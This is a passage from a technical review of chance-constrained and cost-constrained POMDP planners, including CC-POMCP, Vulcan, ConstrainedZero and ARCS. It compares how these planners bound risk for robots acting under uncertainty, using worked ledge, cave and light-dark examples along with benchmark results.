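Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover has to collect the good rocks on a grid and leave the bad ones. They assigned a cost of 1 to each attempt to sense whether a rock was good and to each poorly rewarded action, and limited the average discounted total to 1. The constraint therefore limits how often the rover can sense, although sensing cannot destroy it. In the largest version, with over seven million states, CC-POMCP had an average cost of 0.69, compared with 16.27 for the baseline. On the video game Pong, where the cost measured how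 far the paddle strayed from the centre, CC-POMCP had an average cost of 49.95 when the limit was 50, but 25.36 when the limit was 20, which is over a quarter too high.

CC-POMCP works only with a modest number of possible actions and observations. If a sensor reports a continuous distance, no two simulated readings are the same, so every run creates a new branch and the tree never grows deep. A 2023 successor, CPOMCPOW, solves this with progressive widening, which allows a new branch only when the existing ones have had enough visits. For example, if the number of branches is capped at twice the square root of the number of visits, 100 visits produce at most 20 branches, and later runs have to reuse them.

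A more serious weakness of both planners is that they use one λ for the whole tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the planner has to change its strategy after the first action to find the best plan. With a high λ, the search concentrates on a plan that is safe but earns little, and with a low λ it concentrates on one that breaks the limit. Hardly any simulated runs reach the plan in between. The paper's method gives each point in the tree its own λ, which rises or falls according to the costs in the branches below that point.

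They tested this on a version of the light-dark problem with a forbidden region just beyond the light, at positions above 12. The robot has to approach the light to localise, but it is unsure where it starts, so a step of 10 towards the light might take it too far. The largest safe step is 5. In 100 runs for each planner, the one with separate weights chose the step of 5 82% of the time, compared with 65% for CPOMCPOW. The share of runs that went over the cost limit fell from 10% to 2%, and the average reward hardly changed.

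In Stocco and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, CC-POMCP settled on a low λ and opened a door immediately. With separate weights, the planner used a higher λ at the start than later, so it listened first, and the share of runs over the limit fell from 59% to 27%. As in the drone example, CC-POMCP met its expected-cost constraint even though most of its runs went over the limit. Its average cost was 0.66, against a limit of 0.9, and the average with separate weights was 0.30. Separate weights did not help in a carbon-storage problem that allowed no leakage, where 80% of runs broke the limit with a single weight and 90% with separate ones, though each planner had only ten runs. Stocco and colleagues also warn that the search may take longer to converge because each λ must converge separately, and that stopping it early leaves no guarantee of safety.

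Other planners change how the search handles the limit. *Threshold UCT* (2024) uses Pareto curves, which record the trade-off between reward and cost, and compares this approach with CC-POMCP and another planner, RAMCP. RAMCP searches without applying the limit, then solves a linear program to find the best mixture of sampled plans that meets it. This could work badly on the ledge. Stopping after conflicting readings earns nothing, so a search for success alone would concentrate on one look followed by a turn. The planner might then have few samples of the only useful policy that meets the limit.

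### A limit for every history

Ayton and Williams object to a fixed risk limit for a different reason. If the limit is low, an underwater vehicle stays away from rocks even when the best samples are beside them. If it is high, the vehicle goes close to the rocks for samples that are only slightly better. They therefore let the designer specify a risk bounding function Δ(x), the highest acceptable probability of failure for a policy whose expected reward is x. The function must be non-decreasing and concave, so each additional point of reward justifies no more extra risk than the one before.

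On the ledge with a 3% chance of a fall on each trip, two looks carry an execution risk of about 6.1%. Suppose the risk limit is Δ(x) = 0.05√x, where x is the policy's average reward. If the goal is worth 1 point, the two-look policy earns 0.85 on average and the limit is 4.6%, so the robot stays where it is. If the goal is worth 2 points, the policy earns 1.70 on average and the limit is 6.5%, so the robot may go. A constant limit would permit the policy in both cases or in neither.

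A penalty cannot always reproduce such a rule, even with perfect tuning. Ayton and Williams give an example with three actions in which no penalty weight selects the right one. To construct another, suppose three routes earn 1, 2 and 4 points on average, with failure risks of 0, 0.8% and 2%, and let Δ(x) = 0.004x. The 4-point route exceeds its risk limit of 1.6%, so the best permitted route is the 2-point one. But a planner takes the 4-point route if its penalty weight is below 150 and the 1-point route if the weight is above 150. A planner that may randomise can choose between those two routes by tossing a coin, which earns 2.5 points on average at a risk of 1%, exactly the limit for that reward.

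The difficulty in searching under such a limit is that risk taken in one branch affects how much is acceptable in the others. Vulcan, Ayton and Williams's planner, avoids this by checking each possible history on its own. For a history in which the robot survives actions with immediate risks r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, they define the sequence execution risk as

ser = [1 − ∏(1 − rᵢ)] / ∏(1 − rᵢ)

For a history that ends in failure, it is zero. They prove that its average over all the histories a policy can produce equals the policy's execution risk. So if no history exceeds a constant limit, the policy's execution risk doesn't either. When the limit is a risk bounding function Δ(x), the planner compares each history with the limit for the expected reward of that history's actions. Because Δ(x) is concave, the bound also holds for the whole policy.

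Ayton and Williams developed Vulcan for agents that can observe their state, but the formula also works for the ledge robot if we treat its belief as the state. When the readings agree, the robot survives two trips with a 2% risk each and a turn with a risk of about 0.28%, so the sequence execution risk is 4.41%. When they conflict, the robot takes only the two trips, and the sequence execution risk is 4.12%. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.867 and 0.091, and counting failures as zero gives an average of 4.2%, the same execution risk as before.

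Assigning zero to failed histories is important for a robot that has to take its risk first, because a run that ends on the first trip past the ledge contains danger and no reward. If the planner required the reward in each such history to justify the risk, it would forbid every policy that accepts danger early for the sake of a later reward. Ayton and Williams chose the definition for this reason, and they compensate for the zeros by inflating the figure for the histories that survive.

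Because of this inflation, Vulcan can reject a policy that meets the limit. With a limit of 4.3%, looking twice would be acceptable, but the history in which the two readings agree has a sequence execution risk of 4.41%, so Vulcan rejects the policy. Vulcan also cannot use the unused risk from a safe branch to offset a more dangerous one. With a limit of 5.6%, the best deterministic policy turns immediately after a first reading of A and looks again after a first reading of B, which succeeds with probability 0.899. But the history in which the robot reads A and turns has a sequence execution risk of 7.4%, so Vulcan chooses two looks in every case, which succeeds with probability 0.867.

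The search follows UCT. When a simulated history reaches the last step and breaks its limit, Vulcan deletes the final action. If a situation has no actions left, Vulcan deletes the action that led there. After the search, a cleanup step checks the outcomes of the chosen policy that no simulated run has reached. If the planner stops early, the guarantee covers only the part of the tree it has explored. In the tests, Vulcan's predicted reward sometimes fell during longer searches, as it ruled out some high-reward policies that were too dangerous.

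On a gambling problem with ten plays, in which a machine might break down and end the game, RAO\* took 3,516 seconds to find the best policy. Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, and its policies earned 1.2% less on average than the best one. But RAO\* was about twice as fast on problems with up to seven plays. In a larger test, Vulcan planned for three minutes for a vehicle with about 35 trillion possible histories. The resulting policy sent the vehicle through a narrow gap between two obstacles when earlier samples were promising and kept it away when they were poor. The vehicle learned about the samples but not about its position, because the uncertainty in its position grew by a fixed amount at every step regardless of what it observed.

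### A network that predicts failure

ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, searches over beliefs with a chance constraint and replaces the rollouts with a neural network. It extends the planner BetaZero, which adapted the game-playing program AlphaZero to problems with hidden states. For each belief, the network outputs a probability for each action and predicts the future reward and the probability of failure.

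The network learns from the planner's own simulated missions. At each step of a mission, the program records the belief, the weight the search gave each action, and the reward from that point on. It also records a label that is 1 if the mission fails at that step or later and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network to match these records, and the improved network then guides the search in a new batch of missions. Since the label covers the rest of the mission, the third output estimates the execution risk of continuing with the planner's current policy.

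This goes some way towards solving the problem that defeated the simple baseline. Random rollouts made the ledge robot's first look appear 51% dangerous. A well-trained network would recognise that a robot with a belief of 0.95 usually looks again and turns only if the readings agree, and would predict a remaining risk of about 2.2%. The search combines this prediction p′ with the immediate risk p:

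p ← p + δ(1 − p)p′

With δ = 1, the risk calculated for the look is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0224 = 0.042, which is correct. A δ below 1 would favour plans that delay danger, as a discounted limit does. The planner then estimates the risk of taking action a from belief b as F(b, a), the average of these figures over all simulated runs that took a from b. This average includes runs in which the search was only trying out a poor continuation.

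The assumption that present and later failures are independent matters because Moss and colleagues' belief update does not remove the states in which the robot would already have failed. For example, the robot driving beside a wall has a 1% chance that its position estimate is badly wrong. If it observes nothing on the way, its belief stays the same, and applying the formula repeatedly over 100 steps gives a risk of 63% instead of 1%. This overestimate could lead the planner to reject a good route.

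The network also receives only a summary of the belief, which in the light-dark problem is the mean and standard deviation. A robot that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres along a corridor has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, but a robot whose belief is a single broad peak around 20 metres can have the same values. The network makes the same prediction for both, although a landmark that distinguishes the two possible positions would help only the first robot. The search can partly correct this because it updates the full belief with each simulated observation.

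### A threshold that moves

At each belief, the search considers only actions whose estimated risk F(b, a) is at or below a threshold. Among these it favours actions with high estimated reward, few visits so far and a high probability from the network. Moss and colleagues could have fixed the threshold at the designer's limit, Δ₀, but then the search might find no permitted action at all. They adjust it instead, using a simplified form of adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping a stream of predictions within their stated error rate. After each update of an action's estimated risk, the threshold Δ(b) changes as follows:

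if F(b, a) > Δ(b), it rises by η(1 − Δ₀)

if F(b, a) ≤ Δ(b), it falls by ηΔ₀

where η is a small step size. The planner then clips the threshold so that it lies between the lowest and the highest estimated risk among the actions available at that belief. When it selects an action, it uses either this threshold or Δ₀, whichever is higher.

The rule tolerates more risk when the risk turns out higher than expected. Moss and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold can be too strict or too lax for a particular belief, so the planner should adjust it in response to what the search finds. The rule also lets the planner keep exploring an action that looks too dangerous early in the search, in case its estimated risk falls.

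Suppose the ledge robot has a 5% risk limit and can look or turn but not wait. The estimated risk is 0.5 for each turn and 0.04 for the look, and the threshold is 0.05. Let η = 0.01 so that the changes are visible. A simulation with high risk raises the estimate for the look to 0.08, and two with lower risk bring it back down.

| Estimated risk of the look | Change in the threshold | Threshold before clipping | Threshold after clipping |
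|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | +0.0095 | 0.0595 | 0.0800 |
| 0.060 | −0.0005 | 0.0795 | 0.0795 |
| 0.045 | −0.0005 | 0.0790 | 0.0790 |

Without clipping, the planner would have had no permitted action after the first of these simulations. Clipping raises the threshold to 0.08, so the search can continue and find that the look is acceptable. But the threshold then falls slowly. Cancelling one ordinary rise takes 19 falls, and this threshold would need another 58 updates to return to 0.05. Until then, the robot may take any action with an estimated risk of up to about 8%.

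If the robot can also wait, however, a single bad estimate can keep it from ever gathering information. Waiting has an estimated risk of zero, so clipping no longer raises the threshold, which is 0.0595 after the pessimistic simulation. This threshold permits waiting but rules out the look, whose estimated risk is 0.08. Every later simulated run from this belief therefore waits, so no new run corrects the estimate for the look, and the threshold gradually returns to 0.05.

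The planner always chooses an action. If every available action has a risk above the threshold, clipping raises the threshold until the least dangerous one passes, whether its risk is 6% or 60%. A designer who wants the robot to stop in such a case has to include a safe stop among its actions. Because the planner never uses a threshold below Δ₀, the adjustment can only loosen the designer's limit.

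Moss and colleagues cite a proof by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that the adaptive threshold converges to the desired target. This convergence does not limit how often the robot fails. Without clipping, N updates that include R rises change the threshold by η(R − Δ₀N) in total. If the threshold settles, the share of updates in which the estimate exceeds it must therefore approach Δ₀ over many updates. If every action has a true and correctly estimated risk of 30%, and Δ₀ is 5%, the threshold climbs to about 0.30 and hovers there. The estimate then exceeds the threshold in one update out of twenty, which meets the 5% target, but the robot still fails 30% of the time.

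### One failure in a hundred runs

The main test was a light-dark problem on a line. The robot moves up or down one unit at a time, and its readings are most accurate at position 10. It has to stop within one unit of the origin, which earns 100 points, discounted by the time it takes. Stopping anywhere else is a failure. Moss and colleagues ran each version of the planner 100 times with Δ₀ = 0.01.

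| Version | Share of runs that failed | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 13.07 |
| Fixed threshold, no adaptation | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 | 1.86 |
| Network's action probabilities alone | 0.01 | 12.88 |
| Network's reward prediction alone | 0.72 | 28.00 |
| Network's failure prediction alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The reckless versions have higher returns because failure is not penalised in this problem and going to the light takes time. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a return of 13 would mean stopping correctly after about 19 steps, and a return of 27 would mean stopping after about two steps and being right a third of the time. Here the limit on failure makes the robot go to the light, without any reward for information.

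Adapting the threshold clearly matters in this test, since chance cannot explain the difference between 1 failure and 66. It is less clear which part of the adaptation is responsible. The planner with a fixed threshold did about as badly as one that considers only predicted reward, which suggests that its safety rule had almost no effect. This could happen if the planner often found no permitted action, as Lee and colleagues' baseline did. For the reported results, Moss and colleagues set η to 0.00001, so each increase adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and raising the threshold from 1% to 2% would take over a thousand increases. Any large change must therefore come from clipping, but they did not test clipping without the gradual adjustment. With larger values of η, the threshold loosened faster, and the robot earned more and failed more often.

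One failure in 100 runs is also too little evidence to tell whether the planner meets its 1% limit. Even if the true probability of failure were 4.7%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no more than one failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

Most of the online search could apparently be dropped after training. A robot that follows only the network's action probabilities fails as rarely and earns 12.88, within the margin of error of 13.07. The search still matters during training, because the network learns from the search's choices. Choosing actions by the failure prediction alone works poorly, perhaps because the network saw few examples of the beliefs that such a cautious robot reaches.

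Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000, with 100 as the standard value, and report that ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than BetaZero did with any of them, and varied less between runs. BetaZero also performed well with a suitable penalty. ConstrainedZero has the practical advantage that the designer can state a target once, whereas each new penalty in BetaZero changes the rewards the network learns from.

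The test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is accepting danger in order to localise. Walking to the light is safe, and only the final stop can fail. All the risk therefore comes after the robot has localised, whereas the two-look policy by the ledge takes nearly all its risk before. The test also barely exercises the formula for combining present and later risk, because no run contains more than one dangerous action. Stocco and colleagues used a version with a forbidden region beyond the light, which is more like the ledge problem, but nobody has published results for ConstrainedZero on it in the same study.

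In one of the other two tests, an aircraft has to avoid another by climbing or descending, with as few alerts and reversals as possible. ConstrainedZero had no collisions in 100 runs, compared with three for the version with a fixed threshold. This is weak evidence that adaptation helped, because even with a true collision risk of 3%, about one in twenty sets of 100 runs would have no collisions. In the other test, the planner injects carbon dioxide underground and can drill wells to learn about the rock. The limit on the probability of a leak was 5%. ConstrainedZero leaked in 5 of 100 runs and scored 2.62, while the fixed-threshold version leaked in 69 and scored 6.18. Five leaks in 100 runs is compatible with a true probability of up to about 10%.

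Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the limit during planning, based on approximate predictions, can make the robot deviate from its safety target. But they note that a fixed limit does not guarantee the target either, and that the adaptive limit came closer to it in their experiments. They also note that training takes more computing power than many other POMDP planners need.

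## 2022 to 2025: what remains of the risk limit after each observation

An online planner makes a new plan after every observation, and each new plan needs a risk limit. For the robot by the ledge, reusing the designer's limit each time defeats the purpose of having one.

### A fresh limit after every look

At Δ = 0.05, the planner rejects one look followed by a turn, because that policy has an execution risk of 0.069. It sends the robot out to look twice instead. If the robot survives the first trip and reads A, its belief is 0.95, and the planner starts again with a new limit of 0.05. An immediate turn fails with probability 0.05, which just meets the limit. It also succeeds with probability 0.95, compared with 0.884 for looking again, so the planner chooses the turn. The same happens after a reading of B. The robot therefore follows the policy the planner first rejected, and its risk over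 the whole run is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069.

Each plan meets a 5% limit measured from the time of planning, but the second plan leaves out the 2% risk that the robot has already taken. Allowing for the reset in the first plan would not help. A planner that accounted for the early turn would calculate a total risk of 0.069 for any policy that begins with a look, so it would keep the robot where it is, even though a policy with a risk of 0.042 exists.

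Carrying forward the remaining risk budget, as RAO\* does, fixes this. The 0.0306 left after the first trip is too little for an immediate turn but enough for a second look, so the new plan matches the old one.

The two plans agree because the two-look policy never needs more than the remaining budget. But a planner that checks the limit only at the start may choose a policy that exceeds the budget after one observation and stays well under it after another. If the robot then replans with the remaining budget, it has to abandon the original plan.

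### The rocky tunnel

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of rocks, which damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. Before choosing, the rover observes the terrain in tunnel A, and the observation is right 80% of the time.

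A rover that takes tunnel A whatever it observes has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the tunnel looks rocky and 2 if it looks clear. The two observations are equally likely, so the average is 5 and the policy meets the constraint. It also earns the most, so it is optimal. The rover therefore enters tunnel A even after observing that it is probably rocky, although it could take the clear one. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that it comes from the constraint's definition, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Banning random choices would not remove it either, since this policy is already deterministic.

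The policy also breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most planning algorithms rely. The principle holds that whatever remains of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the situation the agent has reached. This lets a planner solve each later situation separately and then combine the answers. In the cave, however, what the rover should do after seeing rocks depends on what it would have done after seeing a clear tunnel. Crossing is acceptable only because the other branch costs 2. If that branch cost 4, the average would be 6 and crossing would break the constraint, even though the rocky tunnel was unchanged.

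The planner can replan consistently without changing the constraint if it records how much of the limit it has assigned to each observation, here 8 for "rocky" and 2 for "clear", and uses the recorded amount when it replans. Santana and colleagues' separate limit for each observation works on this principle. The average risk then stays within the limit and the second plan matches the first, but the rover still drives over the rocks. Recording the amounts prevents the excess total risk caused by resetting the limit. It does not correct the separate fault of offsetting high risk after one observation with low risk after another, which keeps the total within the limit but exposes some robots to a danger they have detected and could avoid.

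### A limit at every history

Ho and colleagues remove the second fault by applying the constraint again after every possible history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that the policy can produce. They call the new model a recursively constrained POMDP. If W(h) is the expected cost already charged along history h, the policy must satisfy

W(h) + γᵗ V_C(b) ≤ c

where c is the designer's threshold, b is the belief after h, t is the number of steps taken, and V_C(b) is the expected cost of the rest of the policy. The same condition can be written as V_C(b) ≤ d(h), where d(h) is the remaining budget. It starts at c and follows Kim and colleagues' update for admissible cost, which Ho and colleagues turn into a requirement that every reachable belief must meet.

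In the ledge example, with a failure cost of 1 and γ = 1, the budget after the first trip is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. This is slightly less than 0.0306 because this update does not adjust for survival. An immediate turn would still exceed the budget, but a second look would still fit within it.

The budget depends on the action but not on what the robot then observes, so risk left unused after one observation cannot be used after another. When a limit of 0.056 applies only at the start, the best deterministic policy turns immediately after a reading of A, looks again after B, and succeeds with probability 0.899. The recursive constraint leaves a budget of 0.036 after either reading, which is too small for an immediate turn, so the robot has to look twice in both cases and its probability of success falls to 0.867.

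The constraint still limits expected cost. If tunnel A looks clear, the rover may enter it at an expected cost of 2, although one rover in five will meet rocks and incur a cost of 10. Ho and colleagues consider a ban on every possible violation too conservative when the state is hidden, because an agent that is never certain could hardly act. Their rule allows a robot's actual cost to exceed its budget because of something it does not know, but its expected cost, given what it does know, must stay within the budget.

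Ho and colleagues prove that the new model recovers most of the properties lost under the old constraint. If any policy satisfies all the limits, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The proof considers a policy that chooses at random between several actions at some history. Each of those actions can occur, so each must satisfy the later limits by itself, and the planner can pick the best one without losing reward. On the ledge at Δ = 0.05, this requirement rules out the random mixture of one look and two looks that raised the probability of success to 0.886. They also prove that optimal policies satisfy Bellman's principle once the state includes both the belief and the remaining budget. Repeated Bellman updates then converge to the optimal reward, provided that the planner starts with the correct set of situations from which the limits can still be satisfied.

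The ARCS algorithm first computes a policy that keeps expected cost as low as possible, which it uses as a fallback at the edge of its search. It then grows a tree whose nodes each store a belief, the remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on reward and cost. In each round, it samples new nodes, half the time at random and half the time where the reward looks most promising. It then updates the bounds from the new nodes back to the root and discards branches that cannot meet their budget or cannot be optimal.

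A tree of finite depth cannot show directly that a policy will stay within budget forever, so ARCS calculates how long the fallback is guaranteed to stay within it. If the fallback costs at most 1 per step, the budget is 3 and γ is 0.95, the guarantee covers three steps, which cost at most 2.85 in total, but not a fourth, which could bring the total to 3.71. If the fallback costs nothing, as waiting does by the ledge, the guarantee lasts forever. When ARCS finishes, its policy meets every limit and comes within a chosen margin of the best possible reward. But it may never finish on some problems, because this calculation is cautious and the search may have to go infinitely deep.

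### What the benchmarks measured

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that applies the limit only at the start. They also ran a version of CGCP that replans at every step and carries the remaining budget forward. The table gives the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero, followed by the average reward.

| Problem | CGCP | CGCP, replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
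| Simplified cave | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Three tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |
| Rocksample, 4 rocks | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| Rocksample, 7 rocks | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| Rocksample, 8 rocks | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |

CGCP exceeded the cost limit in more than a third of runs on every problem in the table, although its average cost was near or below the limit. In the problem with three tunnels, the most rewarding tunnel has an 80% chance of rocks, the second has a 40% chance and the third has none. CGCP took the first tunnel in 51% of the runs in which it had observed rocks there. ARCS never took it, and chose between the other two according to what it observed in the second.

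The middle column shows that careful accounting is not enough if the first plan doesn't allow for it. In the simplified cave, the rover can go around the tunnels for a reward of 10 and a guaranteed cost of 5, or approach them and look. CGCP approaches because it plans to take tunnel A whatever the rover sees, for a reward of 12. If the rover then sees rocks, the replanned policy has to avoid tunnel A and the alternative earns nothing, so the average reward drops to about 6. ARCS takes this into account and goes around. On the smallest Rocksample problem, replanning made both measures worse. The replanning figures are less precise than the others because they come from 100 runs rather than 1,000.

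We can learn little about danger from most of these problems. The cost comes largely from sensing in Rocksample and in Lee and colleagues' tests, and from listening in Ho and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, so exceeding the cost limit means gathering too much information. Only the cave and the tunnels include physical damage, and on the tunnels ARCS's reward was about a third lower than CGCP's.

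ARCS also has difficulty with larger problems. It treats the same belief with two different budgets as separate situations, so it cannot reuse results from one for the other. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, an ordinary POMDP solver reached a guaranteed reward of 23.9 within 300 seconds on the Rocksample problem with seven rocks, while ARCS reached 14.9. On a version with almost 250,000 states, ARCS and CGCP both found only the policy of driving straight to the exit.

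The cave example also shows that an observation can lower the achievable reward under the recursive limit. Without a sensor, a rover at the tunnels would face a 50% chance of rocks in tunnel A, an expected cost of exactly 5, and could cross for a reward of 12. With the sensor, it is not allowed to cross after seeing rocks, so the best available policy goes around and earns 10. Extra information never harms an agent without constraints, because the agent can ignore it, but the recursive limit applies to the rover's updated belief, so the rover cannot ignore what it sees. A planner that maximises reward may therefore avoid looking, which is a problem for a robot that needs to localise.

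NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which helped to fund the work, had practical reasons for wanting limits that hold throughout a mission. *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, a project poster by Rossi, Feather and colleagues (2023), gives examples of mission goals, such as collecting as many good samples as possible while keeping the probability of hardware failure below 0.00001, or returning as much data as possible with less than a 0.0001 probability that the battery voltage drops too low. Confirming the first limit by trial, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. A bound that the planner can prove is therefore attractive, although it is only as reliable as the model behind it. Rossi and colleagues planned a later demonstration on a robot in the laboratory's Mars Yard.

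### Penalty weights that follow the budget

A remaining budget also steers the separate penalty weights that Stocco and colleagues use in Monte Carlo tree search. A new history starts with its parent's weight. After each simulated run through that point, the weight changes by

λ(h) ← max(0, λ(h) + α [Q_C(h, a) − d(h)])

where α is a step size, Q_C(h, a) is the estimated cost of action a and everything after it, and d(h) is the remaining budget. The planner updates d(h) as Ho and colleagues do, but with the average cost observed in its simulations. They call the method recursive dual ascent, after the mathematical name for adjusting λ in this way.

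An invented example shows what separate weights change. An agent first chooses between a reckless route, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, and a careful route. On the careful route it then chooses between a cautious option, with a reward of 1 and no cost, and a middle option, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.8. The cost limit is 1, and there is no discounting. The planner prefers the middle option to the reckless route only if λ is above (4 − 2) / (2 − 0.8), or about 1.67. It prefers the middle option to the cautious one only if λ is below 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. No single weight satisfies both conditions. A planner with one weight settles at λ = 1.5 and chooses the reckless route or the cautious option with equal probability. This earns 2.5 on average at an average cost of 1, but half the runs cost 2.

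With separate weights, λ falls to zero on the careful route, where even the higher-cost option is within budget, and stays near 1.67 at the start. The agent takes the middle option in five-sixths of runs and the reckless one in the rest. It earns 2.33 on average instead of 2.5, and only a sixth of the runs go over the limit. The average cost is the same as before, so an expected-cost constraint alone would not favour this policy. The single weight gives the higher average reward, as Lee and colleagues' theory predicts after a long enough search.

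The published results show a similar trade-off in the tiger problem, where fewer runs exceeded the limit but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. In the light-dark problem, the gain came mostly from better use of the search. The planner tried the largest safe step towards the light in 63% of its simulated runs, and the larger step that might take the robot into the forbidden region in 2%. For the planner with one weight, these figures were 49% and 9%.

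Separate weights guide the search towards the remaining budget but do not enforce it. Ho and colleagues left online planners such as CC-POMCP out of their comparison because these planners give no guarantee when the search stops early. Stocco and colleagues suggest that their method could still be used as an online planner for recursively constrained POMDPs, which would extend those models to problems too large for ARCS.

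### Confidence over future beliefs

Andrey Zhitnikov and Vadim Indelman object to averaging over observations at all. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, they replace the average with two separate requirements. The inner one applies to a sequence of future beliefs. In its safety version, every belief in the sequence must give the robot at least a probability δ of being in a safe state. The outer one limits how often the inner one may fail:

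Pr[every future belief b satisfies Pr(safe state | b) ≥ δ] ≥ 1 − ε

The outer probability covers the observations the robot may receive. Here δ is a minimum level of safety, so a value of 0.95 allows a 5% chance of being in danger.

Two actions illustrate how this rule differs from a chance constraint. After the first, the robot always has a 4% chance of being in an unsafe state. After the second, an observation tells it whether this chance is zero or 8%, which are equally likely. A chance constraint that averages over the observations gives both actions a risk of 4%. With δ = 0.95, the first action always satisfies the inner requirement, while the second fails it half the time and is acceptable only if ε is at least 0.5. Zhitnikov and Indelman regard this sensitivity as the main advantage of their rule, because an average doesn't show how the danger is distributed. But the only difference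 between the actions may be that the second gives the robot a better sensor. The observation then reveals a danger that was there anyway, so with a strict ε the rule can discourage information gathering, as the recursive limit does in the cave.

With ε = 0, every future belief must satisfy the safety condition. Zhitnikov and Indelman say this is very close to a chance constraint reapplied at every belief where the robot still has a decision to make. One difference is that the chance constraint removes unsafe states before each belief update, while the probabilistic constraint keeps them. Keeping them lets the planner use the same predicted observations for rewards and safety, which simplifies the computation.

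If the planner keeps unsafe states in the belief, the limit applies to the risk in each belief but not to the risk over the whole execution. Suppose a robot makes ten moves, and after each one there is a 4% chance that it is touching an obstacle. Each belief is 96% safe, so it passes with δ = 0.95. If the model lets the robot continue after a collision, the contacts may occur in different runs, and up to 40% of runs could then include a collision.

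The rule also depends on whether the robot can tell that it has failed. If the ledge robot could not detect a fall, its belief after one look would give it a 98% chance of being safe, which passes the test. If it can detect a fall, it will be certain in 2% of cases that it has fallen. Those beliefs fail any test, so the rule forbids the look when ε = 0.

The planner checks a finite number m of simulated observation sequences and can often stop early. With m = 100 and ε = 0.05, it can accept a plan as soon as 95 sequences have passed and reject it as soon as six have failed. With ε = 0, a single failure is enough to reject a plan, so the planner can discard an action at the first unsafe belief it reaches in the tree. Every remaining action has passed and needs no further check, whereas RAO\* would require one. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that their planners were much faster than a chance-constrained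 baseline in simulation and performed equally well on collisions. The guarantee covers only the sampled sequences. With 50 sequences, an event that has a 2% probability goes unseen 36% of the time.

The inner requirement can limit conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of cases, instead of the probability of safety. For example, two beliefs may each give a robot a 5% chance of being over a boundary, by a centimetre in one case and by two metres in the other. Their conditional value at risk can differ even though the probability is the same.

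The planner can also require a minimum gain in information. Zhitnikov's doctoral thesis, *Simplification for Efficient Decision Making Under Uncertainty with General Distributions* (2024), describes using such a constraint to decide when a robot should stop exploring. In the ledge example, a designer might require each further look to reduce entropy by at least 0.2 bits with probability at least 0.9, provided that the robot survives. The first look gains 0.71 bits whatever the reading. The second gains 0.26 bits if the readings agree, which happens with probability 0.905, so it just qualifies. After two readings that agree, less than 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain, so a third look could not meet the requirement. The thesis also lists a journal version of the safety work and a sequel, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), which brings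 the constraint to Monte Carlo tree search.

### How tight the limit should be at each depth

A chance constraint that applies at every belief needs a limit for each depth of the tree, or number of steps into the future. Zhitnikov and Indelman say that, as far as they know, nobody has settled how to choose these limits. They start by using the same limit at every depth.

| Decision point | Risk ahead if the robot looks twice | Same limit at every depth | Remaining budget |
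|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first look | 0.042 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the first reading | 0.0224 | 0.05 | 0.0306 |
| After two readings that agree | 0.0028 | 0.05 | 0.0108 |

A constant limit is far looser than necessary once the robot has localised. This causes harm only when the robot replans, because the loose limit after the first reading is then the only one that applies. Within a single plan, the limit at the start still covers the whole run.

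A designer could instead fix a falling schedule, such as 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, which suits a robot that takes its risk first. But if the robot has to wait one step before setting out, perhaps for a door to open, its limit falls to 0.03 even though it has taken no risk. It then can't use the two-look policy, which needs 0.042. The remaining budget avoids this problem because it falls only when the robot takes a risk. With a discount factor γ below 1, however, the budget grows while the robot waits, because each update divides it by γ. At γ = 0.95, Ho and colleagues' update raises a budget of 0.05 to 0.068 after six idle steps, enough to allow one look and an immediate turn.

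### Who pays for an unlucky observation

Kim and colleagues' objection to applying the limit in the middle of a run matters most for a robot that has to take its risk early. Suppose a robot that survives its first trip past the ledge has a 2% chance of slipping onto a loose shelf. It knows when this has happened, and from the shelf everything it can do, including staying still, carries a 30% risk of a fall. With the two-look policy in all other cases, the execution risk is

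0.02 + 0.98 × (0.98 × 0.0224 + 0.02 × 0.30) = 0.047

This is within the 5% limit, and the robot reaches its goal at least 85% of the time. A planner that applies the limit only at the start sends the robot out. A planner that applies it at every belief forbids the first look, because on the shelf no policy can meet the limit. The robot then never leaves, and the only useful policy is ruled out by a shelf that contributes less than 0.6 percentage points to the total risk.

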